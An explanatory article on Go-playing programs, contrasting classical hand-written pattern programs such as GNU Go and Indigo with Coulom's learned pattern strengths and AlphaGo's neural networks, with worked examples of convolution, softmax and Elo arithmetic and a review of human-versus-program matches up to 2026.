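# Pattern recognition without explicit symbols: AlphaGo and the Go-playing programs

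## Go, symbols and learned representations: the background

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo are computer programs that play the board game Go better than any human being. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built the first two between about 2014 and 2017. The programmer David Wu released KataGo, a free program, in 2019, and volunteers now lend their computers to keep training it. These programs differ from earlier Go software mainly in how they store their knowledge of the game. They use neural networks, which are large arithmetical functions with millions of adjustable numbers set by training on games, instead of hand-written rules about which arrangements of stones are good or bad. This has made them a standard test case in an old argument about whether skill with patterns needs explicit symbols (rules, names, definitions).

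### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, which makes 361 points. Black starts. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, a stone on the edge has three and a stone in the corner has two. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes it from the board.

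A good deal of Go follows from that one rule. Suppose White has surrounded a black group that encloses a single empty point, which players call an eye. White can play in the eye: the stone takes the group's last liberty and the group comes off. Now suppose the group has two separate eyes. A white stone in either of them would have no liberty of its own, and it would capture nothing, because the other eye still gives Black a liberty. The usual rules forbid such a suicidal move. White would have to fill both eyes at once, and can't. So a group with two eyes is safe for good, or "alive". A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is "dead", even if it sits on the board for another hundred moves before anyone bothers to remove it. (There are exceptions, such as standoffs in which neither side can afford to attack.)

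The players compete for territory, which consists of empty points surrounded by one side's stones. At the end they count territory and captured stones, by methods that vary a little between countries, and White adds a fixed bonus for having moved second. The bonus normally includes half a point, which rules out ties. A weaker player can take a handicap of two or more black stones, placed on the board before White's first move.

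Players also talk constantly about shape, their word for how well neighbouring stones work together. Three stones in a straight line in open space have eight liberties. Three stones in an L have seven, because two of them share one. Players call the L an empty triangle, and it is the textbook example of bad shape. Good shape gets liberties, connections and room for eyes out of few stones. In some positions, though, the empty triangle is the only move that works, and strong players spot them. Other configurations can't be judged by local reading at all, notably the ladder, a forced zigzag chase whose result can depend on a stone at the far side of the board, and the cyclic group, which forms a ring around other stones. Trained networks have had trouble with both.

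### Why looking ahead is not enough

In principle, a computer could find the best move by trying every continuation to the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game for Go, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns for chess. Raising the number of moves to the power of the number of turns gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences for Go and 10^124 for chess. Both numbers are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

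A complete search of chess is also infeasible, but chess programs were beating champions in the 1990s by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating which player stood better. This estimate is fairly easy to write as a formula, since a queen is worth more than a pawn and a player who is a queen ahead usually wins. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on a handcrafted formula of this kind.

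In Go, all stones are worth the same, so adding up piece values doesn't help to judge a position. Its value depends on which groups will live and which loose frameworks will become territory, and one often can't tell without playing out the fights. Silver and colleagues recall that researchers believed such an estimate was intractable in Go. The lack of one was probably a bigger obstacle than the number of possible moves, which gets most of the attention in popular accounts.

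### One corner, as a rule and as numbers

A programmer who wants to supply the missing judgement by hand will reach for an explicit symbolic representation: knowledge stored as separate, readable items, such as rules or named patterns, that a program looks up and combines by stated steps. Take a common corner shape. Black has a stone on the 4-4 point, the fourth line from both edges, and White invades underneath it at the 3-3 point. The programmer might enter this:

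> IF Black has a stone on 4-4, AND White has a stone on 3-3, AND the points 3-4 and 4-3 are both empty, THEN Black blocks at 3-4 or 4-3, on whichever side Black has more stones.

Anyone can read the rule, check it against a book, correct it or delete it. It can have a name, such as "3-3 invasion", that other rules can use.

A neural network holds the same knowledge in another form. It receives the board as numbers, say 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty point, and processes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of multipliers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes the sum to the next layer, typically replacing a negative sum with zero. The last layer outputs the answer, for example a probability for every legal move.

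The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. A training program gives the network a position with a target answer, such as the move a strong player chose there, and measures how far the network's answer is from the target. It then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. After millions of positions the network's answers are good, though no one has decided what any particular weight is for.

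Suppose a toy network receives the invaded corner as input, and a layer of five units partway through outputs the numbers (0.9, 0.0, 0.4, 1.3, 0.2). These figures are invented, and a real Go network produces many thousands, but the principle is the same. The list is the network's learned representation of the board, which is the pattern of numbers a trained network computes internally for a given position. No single number in it means "3-3 invasion". The first, third and fourth numbers might all go up when White plays on the 3-3 point, while the fourth also goes up when a nearby group runs short of liberties. Researchers call a representation distributed when, as here, each concept is spread over many numbers and each number helps represent many concepts. The later layers weigh all five numbers together and give the block at 3-4 a probability of, say, 60%.

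(The list is not the same thing as the weights. The weights stay fixed after training and carry over from one board to the next, whereas the network computes a fresh list for every position.)

The two approaches respond differently when the position changes. If Black's stone is one line over, at 4-5 instead of 4-4, the rule no longer applies, and the program gets no advice from it unless somebody wrote another rule for that case. The network's list of numbers changes instead, perhaps to (0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 1.1, 0.2), and the probabilities change with it. The network therefore always gives an answer, but whether the answer is any good depends on whether training covered anything similar, and good and bad answers both appear as a percentage next to a move. A programmer who dislikes the network's advice on this corner has no rule to delete and can only train the network further, which also changes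 weights used for other positions.

AlphaGo still relies partly on explicit symbols, because ordinary code written by people determines which moves are legal and who has won. The program learned only to judge which moves look promising and who is ahead.

### The record

Before AlphaGo, the best programs needed a head start against professionals. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a Japanese professional of the top rank, with four handicap stones. AlphaGo's first public result was a 5–0 win without a handicap over Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, on 5–9 October 2015. Silver and colleagues describe this as the first time a program had beaten a professional in the full game without a handicap, which people in the field had thought was at least a decade away. AlphaGo also won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones, it won 77% of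 the games.

Fan Hui was a European champion, but East Asian players dominate Go. Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo beat 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, was one of the best players alive. The second game included move 37, the most famous move any Go program has made. Lee won the fourth game after three straight defeats, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, told reporters that the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses (Fortune, 2016). In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then first in the world rankings, 3–0. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It trained without any human games and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee.

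To compare programs with one another, researchers use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Each player has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings predicts their results:

> probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A's rating is 230 points higher. The exponent is −230/400, or −0.575, and 10 to that power is about 0.27. One divided by 1.27 is 0.79, so A should win 79% of the games. Silver and colleagues quote the same figure for a 230-point gap, which they equate with roughly one amateur rank. DeepMind later rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and the version that beat Ke Jie at 4,858. The formula predicts 87 wins in 100 for Zero, which won their match 89–11. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, since matches of this kind presumably fed into the ratings. Because the scale gives each player a single number, it can't represent a player who beats one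 particular opponent and loses to everybody else.

### How strong the programs are now

The best recent evidence on the gap between people and programs is a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, ranked first in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap in every game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values this handicap at a lead of about 17 points before White has moved.

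The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move throughout, and according to 羊城晚报 it had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. That restriction matters because these programs play better the longer they look ahead.

Even so, Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. Two days later he won by 4.5 points after four hours and fifty minutes, though at one stage he had thought he was losing. On 21 July he won the deciding game by 11.5 points. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he had planned to avoid fights and take solid territory in that game.

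In the second game Shin started about 17 points ahead and finished 4.5 ahead, so KataGo won back some 12 points. In the third, where 观察者网 puts his opening lead at 18.5, KataGo won back 7. Part of that is ordinary caution, since a player with a big lead will give up points for safety. Still, it is hard to read these games as Shin outplaying the program. He kept enough of his head start to win, which was an achievement because KataGo had beaten other professionals heavily at two stones, and before the match most observers thought a single win would count as success.

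People have not caught up with the top Go programs, although some headlines about Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo suggest they have by leaving out his handicap. Examples are PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), roughly "Shin Jin-seo is first human to break the KataGo wall", though the newspaper did mention the two stones in the summary underneath. Go Magic, a Go teaching site, says in its course description for *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, and that the organisers chose the stones and the extra time to make the chances roughly equal. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol recalls that since retiring he has lost to a program even with two stones, and "barely" won once when it had 20 seconds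 a move and he had unlimited time.

In thirteen years, Go programs have gone from receiving handicap stones from human players to giving them, and the programs that now give them contain almost no written rules about good shape. How do the patterns behind their play form, and how does a program use them to choose a move? Does using them this well amount to understanding them? And how does it affect the case for the view behind symbolic models, that intelligent behaviour rests on explicit symbols and stated steps for combining them?

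## Programs built from hand-written patterns, and why they stayed weak

For about forty years, programmers tried to give computers some judgement in Go by writing rules like the one for the 3-3 invasion, but their programs never got past the level of a middling club player. *Computer Go*, a survey by Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), dates the first attempt to 1960 and credits the first win over a human, an absolute beginner, to a program that Albert Zobrist wrote around 1970.

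### Turning stones into groups

A program starts with a list of 361 points, each black, white or empty. Players see clusters of stones that work together, often without touching, so the program needs a way to find these clusters from the list. Programmers call a set of touching stones a "string" and a set of strings that will live or die together a "group".

In *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition*, Zobrist describes finding groups of stones with simple arithmetic. Each stone of one colour starts with the value 50, each stone of the other colour with −50, and each empty point with 0. The program then makes four passes over the board. On each pass, every positive point adds 1 to its neighbours and every negative point subtracts 1 from them. After the first pass, an empty point between two positive stones holds 2, and one between a positive and a negative stone holds 0. By the fourth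 pass the numbers have spread several points outwards, and a patch of numbers with the same sign counts as a group. Zobrist called the spreading "smearing" and compared it to the flow of heat.

Later programmers called the numbers influence, and most Go programs of the 1990s still computed them in some form. Programmers disagreed about how fast influence should fade with distance from a stone, and they had no theory to settle it. In Go Intellect it halved with each step, while in Many Faces of Go it was inversely proportional to the distance, so it was half as strong at two steps as at one and a third as strong at three.

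Zobrist's program stored its results in twelve arrays the size of the board, one for each feature, and moved templates across them. A template might match a positive number next to a negative one, which marks a border between opposing groups. Such a template is already a hand-written pattern, though it applies to computed features instead of bare stones.

Influence is a poor guide to whether a group will survive. Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox worked on that problem in the 1970s with a program they described in *The Structure and Performance of the INTERIM.2 Go Program* (1979). Wilcox used "sector lines" to divide the board into zones, so that the program could reason about the groups in each. Bouzy and Cazenave consider his program the first to play better than an absolute beginner.

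By the 1990s, programs also used search to test whether strings were connected. For two black strings with a gap between them, Bouzy's program, Indigo, played out the local fight twice, once with Black moving first and once with White moving first. If Black could join the strings even after White moved first, Indigo treated them as one group. Two strings that share two liberties pass this test without much searching, because when White plays on one of the shared points, Black can play on the other.

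### A pattern from GNU Go

With its groups in place, a program of this kind looks for moves, and here the pattern database comes in. GNU Go, a free program whose source code anyone can read, stores its patterns as small drawings made of keyboard characters. This one has the number EB112 and the label "jump under":

```
?X?.?
O.*oo
O....
o....
-----

:8,ed,NULL
```

A capital O is a friendly stone and X is an enemy stone. A dot is an empty point, a small o is either a friendly stone or an empty point, and a question mark can be anything on the board. The dashes are the edge. The pattern shows two friendly stones on the second and third lines, with an enemy stone diagonally above them. The asterisk marks the proposed move, which jumps along the third line and passes underneath the enemy stone.

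The last line holds the advice. The 8 means the pattern applies in all eight rotations and reflections. The letter e means the move makes or secures territory, and d means it defends the friendly groups in the drawing. NULL means the pattern needs no extra check by special code.

During play, GNU Go's matcher scans in a spiral around every point and compares what it finds with the database. When EB112 fits, the program first checks that the opponent couldn't trivially capture a stone on the asterisk. It then records two reasons for the move, territory and defence, and another part of the program converts them into points. If the friendly group was already perfectly safe, the defence is worth zero. The program compares the move's total with those of all the other candidates.

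The program has to look ahead to check some patterns. In the manual's example, an enemy stone sits between two friendly stones, and the proposed move should connect the friendly ones. The program places a friendly stone on the proposed point and lets the enemy stone extend in the other direction. If the program can capture the extended stones, the pattern holds. If it can't, it connects on one side and checks whether an enemy stone that cuts on the other side could be captured immediately. It then removes all the imaginary stones.

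People also chose the values that GNU Go gives to moves. A corner move they marked as urgent gets at least 40, an ordinary standard move at least 27, and a slightly less urgent one at least 20. Certain opening moves get exactly 20.1, so that they tie and the program picks among them at random.

### Adding up the board

To compare candidate moves, a program also needs an estimate of who is ahead. A simple formula gives +1 for every black stone and every empty point with only black neighbours, −1 for the white equivalents and 0 for the rest. It works once the board is nearly full. Human players stop long before that, after about 250 moves by Bouzy and Cazenave's estimate, because both can see who controls each area. Programs that played on until the formula was correct needed about 720 moves.

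Indigo therefore estimated ownership in stages. It first used rules of thumb to count the eyes that each group had or could make. For example, it assumed that an enclosed space with an outer boundary shorter than 6 yields at most one eye, and that one with a boundary longer than 10 yields at least two. Indigo then compared each weak group with the enemy groups around it. It declared a group dead only if the group had too few eyes, too little open space around it, no friendly group to connect to and no neighbouring enemy group that it might beat. It switched a dead group's colour and merged it with its captors. This made the captors bigger and safer, so Indigo judged the groups again, repeating the process until it found no more dead ones. Finally, it added up the points, counting +1 for each of Black's and −1 for each of White's.

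### How well they played

Amateur ranks in Go run from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. Fotland (1993), in *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go*, puts his program at 13 kyu in the United States. He had worked on it part-time for ten years, and it had won the American computer championship three times. Handtalk, the strongest program of the mid-1990s, later received a 3 kyu diploma in Japan for beating human opponents.

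The winner of the Ing Cup, a yearly Taiwanese-sponsored tournament for Go programs, then played handicap games against talented young players. *Computer Go Research* (Müller, 2015) lists wins by Goliath with 17 stones in 1991 and by Handtalk with 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and 11 in 1997. These are very large head starts, since the customary maximum between people is nine stones. But the handicap fell by six stones in six years, which looks like steady progress.

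Ordinary tournament games hid the programs' weaknesses. The top programs carefully avoided weak groups and could play a normal endgame, which was often enough against another cautious program. But Bouzy and Cazenave explain that an opponent who knows a program's weaknesses can beat it easily. In 1998 the professional Janice Kim beat Handtalk after giving it a handicap of more than twenty stones. In August of that year Martin Müller, himself a Go programmer, gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones at the US Go Congress and won. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* uses Müller's game as one of its case studies.

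### Why more rules did not help

The builders mostly blamed their programs' weakness on the difficulty of estimating who was ahead. Go had no quick formula for this, as chess did, so a classical Go program had to run dozens of small searches to evaluate one position. Fotland reports that Many Faces examined fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move, when a chess program on a personal computer could examine 100,000.

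Bouzy and Cazenave argue that the size of the game wasn't the main obstacle to strong Go programs. Solving Go on a 9-by-9 board would require searching a tree of about 10^85 positions, compared with 10^123 for chess. If size were what mattered, programs should have been better at 9-by-9 Go than at chess. But Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, while the best Go programs were still far weaker than people on the 9-by-9 board. This may be because small-board Go had received less work. They reject that explanation but offer little evidence, and a program that one man wrote in his spare time is hardly a fair comparison with Deep Blue.

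Still, one reason to doubt that more labour would have fixed it is that the judgements depend on each other. Whether a black group is dead depends on how strong the white groups around it are, which depends on their own eyes and on whether they can capture the black group, so a mistake in one judgement spreads to the others. Suppose a program wrongly judges a black group of ten stones, with five points of space inside, to be dead. Fifteen points flip from +1 to −1, so the estimate is off by 30 points, and the white stones nearby look safe when they may be in trouble. After an error of that size, almost any move can look good or bad. Fotland therefore wrote his rules to propose only reasonable moves, so that the program would have fewer terrible moves to choose from when its estimate was bad.

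Exceptions also piled up, as GNU Go's manual shows. Adding a capital O to a pattern's advice restricts the pattern to friendly groups that are alive or of unknown status. But a living group can include a few stones that the opponent is about to capture, so a further test rejects the pattern if it contains such stones, unless the proposed move saves them. The matching letter for enemy groups follows a different rule and accepts groups whose survival depends on the next move. Each of these rules has a sensible reason, but every new pattern has to work with all of them.

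Fixed thresholds also cause trouble. GNU Go immediately counts a group as alive if it belongs to a loose framework of 25 points. If the framework has only 5 points, the program counts the group as weak, even when its own search has found that the opponent can't kill it. These thresholds presumably helped on average, or the developers would have removed them, but a strong player doesn't change her mind about a group because its framework has shrunk from 25 points to 24.

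Players also use knowledge that they don't spell out. Bouzy and Cazenave show a finished game in which almost any player can see that certain empty points belong to Black, but they remark that the knowledge needed to explain why would take too long to set out. They are not claiming that experts can't state what they see, and perhaps with enough patience experts could.

Fotland tried to collect patterns from professional games instead of having experts write them. His program replayed the games, and whenever a professional played a move it hadn't considered, it saved the surrounding 8 by 8 square as a new pattern. This was much less useful than he had expected, because the stones in the square often didn't show the reason for the move. Many of the moves belonged to fights too large for the square, and others depended on reading far ahead.

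Explicit knowledge had advantages. Many Faces could print the reason for a move in words, and Fotland could quickly find out which part of the program had caused a bad one. Written rules also did very well on problems with firm boundaries. Thomas Wolf's Gotools, which combines search with many hand-coded patterns, could solve life-and-death problems meant for strong amateurs and even found an error in a published collection. But it needed a completely enclosed position with no more than thirteen empty points, which seldom occurs in real games.

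Bouzy and Cazenave had already reported in their survey that a very simple program with hardly any Go knowledge had beaten much more complex classical programs on the 9 by 9 board, which was the most awkward result for the pattern writers. The simple program judged positions by playing random games from them to the end and counting the results.

### Patterns with learned strengths

In 2007, Rémi Coulom, the French programmer behind Crazy Stone, used both approaches. His *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* keeps patterns as separate items that a person can read, but calculates the value of each from expert games.

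He treats a choice of move as a contest among all the legal moves. Each pattern or feature has a strength, written γ (gamma). A move's strength is the product of the strengths of its features, and its chance of being the expert's choice is its share of the total:

> probability of move i = γ_i / (γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_n)

With only two moves this is the Elo formula for two players, since a rating R corresponds to a strength of 10^(R/400).

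Suppose Black has only three legal moves, all next to White's last stone, which has put a black group in atari (left it with a single liberty). Move A extends that group to rescue it. Move B puts a white group in atari, and move C puts Black's own stone in atari. The strengths below are Coulom's, but the example leaves out his other features to keep the arithmetic short.

| Move | Strengths of its features | Product | Chance |
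|---|---|---|---|
| A: rescue | 11.37 × 4.32 | 49.1 | 86.6% |
| B: threaten | 1.70 × 4.32 | 7.3 | 12.9% |
| C: self-atari | 0.06 × 4.32 | 0.3 | 0.5% |

The factor of 4.32 is for being next to the last move, and it makes no difference here because all three moves have it. Now suppose the black group is caught in a ladder, so extending it only makes the loss bigger. Coulom has a separate feature for this case, with a strength of 0.70 instead of 11.37. Move A falls to about 28%, and B rises to 69%.

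To find the strengths, Coulom counts each expert move as a victory over every other legal move in that position. All strengths start at 1, and the program then corrects them again and again. Apart from a small adjustment that keeps rare features from getting extreme values, the correction amounts to this:

> new strength = old strength × (times experts chose a move with the feature) / (times the model expected them to)

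If experts chose moves with some feature 300 times and the model's expected count was 200, the feature's strength goes up by half. Coulom's expected count takes into account the strength of the competing moves. Earlier methods had mostly counted how often players chose a pattern when it was available. That underrates a good move that often appears alongside better ones, just as a chess player's winning percentage underrates her if she usually plays stronger opponents.

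He fitted the model to 652 games by strong players on an internet server, which took about an hour. On 551 later games, the model's first choice matched the move played 34.9% of the time. He considered this the best rate in the academic literature, though Wistuba et al. (2012) point out that the published rates came from very different amounts of data and kinds of patterns. AlphaGo's network later reached 57%, also on different games.

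Coulom's model predicted moves well, but he writes that a program that always plays the model's top-ranked move is "terribly weak", because it mixes good-looking moves with huge blunders. The patterns became valuable when Crazy Stone used them to guide Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead that concentrates on promising moves. On the full board, Crazy Stone without patterns lost all 192 of its games against GNU Go. When it used patterns both in its random games and to choose which moves to search, it won 37.5%, and with four times as much time it won 57.1%. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, Crazy Stone beat a professional in 2008 with a handicap of eight stones.

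Classical programmers chose the patterns and also decided how much each one counted. Coulom's method separates these two jobs. Coulom decided that ladders mattered and wrote the code that recognises them, but he calculated the values 11.37 and 0.70 from games. This kind of calculation can show that a feature is worthless, but it can't add one that is missing from the list.

The local shapes are a less clear case, since nobody drew them by hand. Coulom's program collected them from the training games, keeping all 16,780 arrangements of stones that appeared at least 625 times. In *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, Stern, Herbrich and Graepel had collected 12 million shapes from 181,000 games in a similar way. Their model predicted moves much better than Coulom's in the opening, but much worse in the middle of the game. Coulom's explanation is that their model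 memorized standard opening sequences, while his smaller model learned more general rules.

Harvesting of this kind finds patterns without a human author, but only by copying and counting. Two shapes that differ by one irrelevant stone are unrelated entries, so evidence about one does not affect the estimated strength of the other. Each feature also multiplies a move's strength by the same amount, whatever else is true of the move. An empty triangle, for example, gets its usual multiplier even in the rare positions that call for one. Coulom thought the assumption of a fixed multiplier was probably wrong and suggested giving common pairs of features their own strengths, but somebody would still have had to choose the pairs.

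## How a network turns a board into a move and a forecast

Like Coulom's model, AlphaGo's policy network takes a position and gives every legal move a probability of being the one a strong player would choose. Somebody had to pick the combinations of features that mattered in Coulom's model, whereas the policy network learns them during training. Each step of the network's calculation is simple arithmetic, and a small part of it can be worked out on paper.

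Take the 3-3 invasion again, with Black to play. The letters a and b mark the two points where Black might block.

```
5  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  a  B  .
3  .  .  W  b  .
2  .  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .
   1  2  3  4  5
```

### The board as a stack of grids

The network receives the position as 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, each 0 or 1. One grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone, another marks the opponent's stones, and a third marks the empty points. Since it is Black's turn, the black stone on 4-4 is marked in the "own stones" grid and the white stone in the "opponent's stones" grid. When the turn passes to White, the colours swap grids, so what the network has learned from Black's moves also applies to White's.

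The number of liberties takes up eight grids, one for stones with a single liberty, one for stones with two, and so on up to eight or more. The white stone on 3-3 has four liberties, so it gets a 1 in the fourth grid and a 0 in the others. Separate grids take more room than a single grid containing the number 4, but they let the network give a large weight to "exactly one liberty", which means the group can be captured on the next move, and treat six and seven liberties as nearly the same.

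The table below gives the full list from Silver and colleagues. The last column shows which items the program reads from the board or game record and which ones hand-written code has to compute.

| Input feature | Grids | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stone colour (own, opponent's, empty) | 3 | Board |
| Turns since a stone was played | 8 | Game record |
| All ones, all zeros | 2 | Constants |
| Liberties | 8 | Code |
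| Opponent's stones that a move would capture | 8 | Code |
| Own stones that a move would leave open to capture | 8 | Code |
| Liberties after a move | 8 | Code |
| Whether a move captures in a ladder | 1 | Code, with look-ahead |
| Whether a move escapes a ladder | 1 | Code, with look-ahead |
| Whether a move is legal and doesn't fill the player's own eye | 1 | Code |
| Whether the player to move is Black (value network only) | 1 | Game record |

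Hand-written code produces 35 of the policy network's 48 grids. Most of it only counts things that follow directly from the rules. If Black blocks at a, for example, the two black stones will have five liberties between them, and the code records that before the network runs. The grid about eyes goes beyond the rules by including advice against filling your own eye, which is usually legal but nearly always terrible. For the ladder grids, the code has to play out the chase. AlphaGo therefore had some built-in Go knowledge, though much less than GNU Go.

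### One convolution by hand

The network processes these grids with filters. A filter is a small block of weights that the program places over each point of the board in turn. At each point, the program multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The results form a new grid. This operation is called a convolution.

AlphaGo's first layer uses filters 5 points wide, and the next eleven layers use filters 3 points wide. The following example filter, A, has invented weights. It is 3 by 3, uses only the three stone-colour grids, and responds to an empty point with a friendly stone to its right and an enemy stone directly below.

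```
           own stones    enemy stones    empty points

weights     0  0  0        0  0  0         0  0  0
            0  0  1        0  0  0         0  1  0
            0  0  0        0  1  0         0  0  0

board       0  0  0        0  0  0         1  1  1
around a    0  0  1        0  0  0         1  1  0
            0  0  0        0  1  0         1  0  1
```

Multiplying each of the 27 weights by its matching board number gives 24 products of 0 and 3 products of 1, which sum to 3. Adding the bias of −2 gives 1.

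When the filter moves one point to the right, its centre is on Black's own stone. The centre is no longer empty, and there is no friendly stone to the right or enemy stone below, so the sum is 0 and the bias makes it −2. The next step, called the rectifier, turns negative numbers into 0. At an empty point with no stones nearby, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, which also becomes 0. In this corner, filter A's output is 1 at point a and 0 everywhere else.

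The bias sets how strict the filter is. With a bias of −2, two matches out of three give 0. With −1, two matches would give 1 and a full match 2, so the filter would respond to near misses too, but less strongly. A trained filter has fractional weights in most positions, and its response will usually vary with how close the match is, whereas GNU Go's pattern EB112 either fits or doesn't.

The match version of AlphaGo had 192 filters in each of these layers, so after the first layer each of the board's 361 points had a list of 192 numbers.

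### Combinations of combinations

Suppose another filter, B, responds to an empty point with a friendly stone above it and an enemy stone to its left. In this corner it gives 1 at point b. The next layer takes the output grids of A and B as its input, just as the first layer took the stones. One of its filters has a weight of 1 for A's output just above the centre, a weight of 1 for B's output just to the right of the centre, and a bias of −1. Centred on White's stone at 3-3, this filter gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

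This filter responds to a white stone diagonally below a black one, with both blocking points open. That is almost the IF part of the hand-written rule for the invasion, but the rule also requires the stones to be in the corner, and the filter would respond the same way in the middle of the board.

The program marks the edge of the board by surrounding the board with a margin of zeros. A point in the margin has a 0 even in the "empty points" grid, where a real empty point has a 1. A 5 by 5 filter centred on the 3-3 point covers lines 1 to 5 and does not reach the margin, so AlphaGo's first layer produces the same numbers at that point for this invasion as for the same two stones in the centre. The second layer can produce different numbers because it also uses the first layer's results from neighbouring points whose windows overlap the margin.

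Without the rectifier, the extra layers would be useless. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so twelve layers would be equivalent to one. The rectifier lets the effect of one feature depend on another, which was impossible with Coulom's fixed multipliers.

The empty triangle is a good illustration. Let T be 1 if a move makes an empty triangle and S be 1 if the same move rescues a group. A later unit could compute T − S and apply the rectifier:

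| Move | T | S | T − S | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless empty triangle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty triangle that rescues a group | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue without an empty triangle | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the last layer subtracts this unit's output from the move's score, the score drops only for the pointless triangle. Training will push the weights towards such a combination if this reduces the error, even if no programmer has thought of it. Units in a real network are rarely this tidy, and researchers need experiments to find out what they respond to.

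Reusing each filter at every point on the board matters as much as stacking the layers, because it greatly reduces the number of weights. The second layer has 192 filters with 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights each, or 331,776 in total. With separate filters for each of the board's 361 points, that layer would need about 120 million weights, while the whole policy network has about 3.9 million.

This saves memory, but it helps learning more. When training adjusts a filter because of an invasion in one corner, the filter's response changes at every other point too, so the network applies what it learns from each example to the whole board. Evidence about one position also carries over to similar ones, unlike in Coulom's collection of shapes. If two shapes differ by one irrelevant stone, most filters give the same or nearly the same numbers for both, so what the network learns from one shape largely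 applies to the other.

Sharing filters across the board doesn't account for rotations and reflections. Filter A gives 0 at point b, even though b is the mirror image of a, so the network needs filter B as well. Silver and colleagues trained the network on all eight orientations of every position. GNU Go built the orientations into its patterns, but Silver and colleagues report that building them into the filters hurts larger networks, because it rules out filters for particular asymmetric shapes. Averaging the finished network's answers over all eight orientations raised the share of human moves predicted by a version with 256 filters per layer from 55.9% to 57.0%, but took eight times as long as using one orientation.

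### From scores to a move and a forecast

After twelve layers, the last filter covers one point at a time. It multiplies the 192 numbers there by 192 weights and adds the products to get a single score for a move at that point. AlphaGo then adds a separate bias for each point, and these biases are the only parameters in the policy network that are specific to a location on the board.

A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With e for the constant 2.718 and s_i for the score of move i:

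> probability of move i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Suppose there were only three legal moves: a block at a, with a score of 3.0, a block at b, with 2.4, and a move elsewhere, with 0.8. Raising e to each score gives 20.1, 11.0 and 2.2, which add up to 33.3. Dividing each number by this sum gives the block at a 60%, the block at b 33% and the other move 7%. In a real position, the sum includes all the legal moves.

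This is Coulom's formula with e^s in place of his strength γ. His strength of 11.37 for rescuing a group corresponds to a score of 2.43, and multiplying strengths is the same as adding scores. Coulom's model can therefore be seen as a single-layer network whose inputs he picked himself. AlphaGo adds twelve layers before that one. They require about 1.4 billion multiplications per position, which took AlphaGo's hardware roughly five milliseconds.

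The value network has nearly the same layers, but it ends in a single number instead of a grid of scores. Its input includes the extra grid for the player's colour, because White's bonus points make the same position worth more to White than to Black. After the convolutions, a one-point filter reduces the 192 grids to one. Each of 256 units then takes a weighted sum of all 361 numbers in that grid, and an output unit combines the 256 results. The tanh function then squeezes the output into the range from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win. For example, a raw output of 0.5 becomes 0.46, and adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts this to a 73% chance of winning.

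Unlike Bouzy's Indigo, the value network has no code that declares a group dead. Its forecast must often depend on whether a group is alive, and that judgement is somewhere in the network's intermediate numbers.

### How far information can travel

Whether Black should block at a or b depends on the stones further along each side, so the score at point a has to take distant stones into account. How distant they can be is easy to work out. A number in the first layer depends on stones up to 2 points away in each direction, because the filter is 5 points wide. Each 3 by 3 layer extends this by 1 point, and the final one-point filter adds nothing:

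> reach on each side = 2 + 11 × 1 = 13 points
> width of the window = 13 + 1 + 13 = 27 points

A 27 by 27 window covers the whole 19 by 19 board only when it is centered on one of the 81 points in the central 9 by 9 square. The window extends 13 points in each direction, but opposite edges of the board are 18 steps apart, so the score for a point on the left edge can't depend on anything beyond the fourteenth line from that edge.

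Point a is on the third line from the left, so its window ends at line 16. The 4-4 point in the next corner is on that line, so a black stone there can just affect the score for the block, but a stone on that corner's 3-3 point, one line further, can't. Distance also matters within the window, because a stone at its edge can affect the score only through the outermost weights of all twelve layers, while a nearby stone can affect it through many paths in the network.

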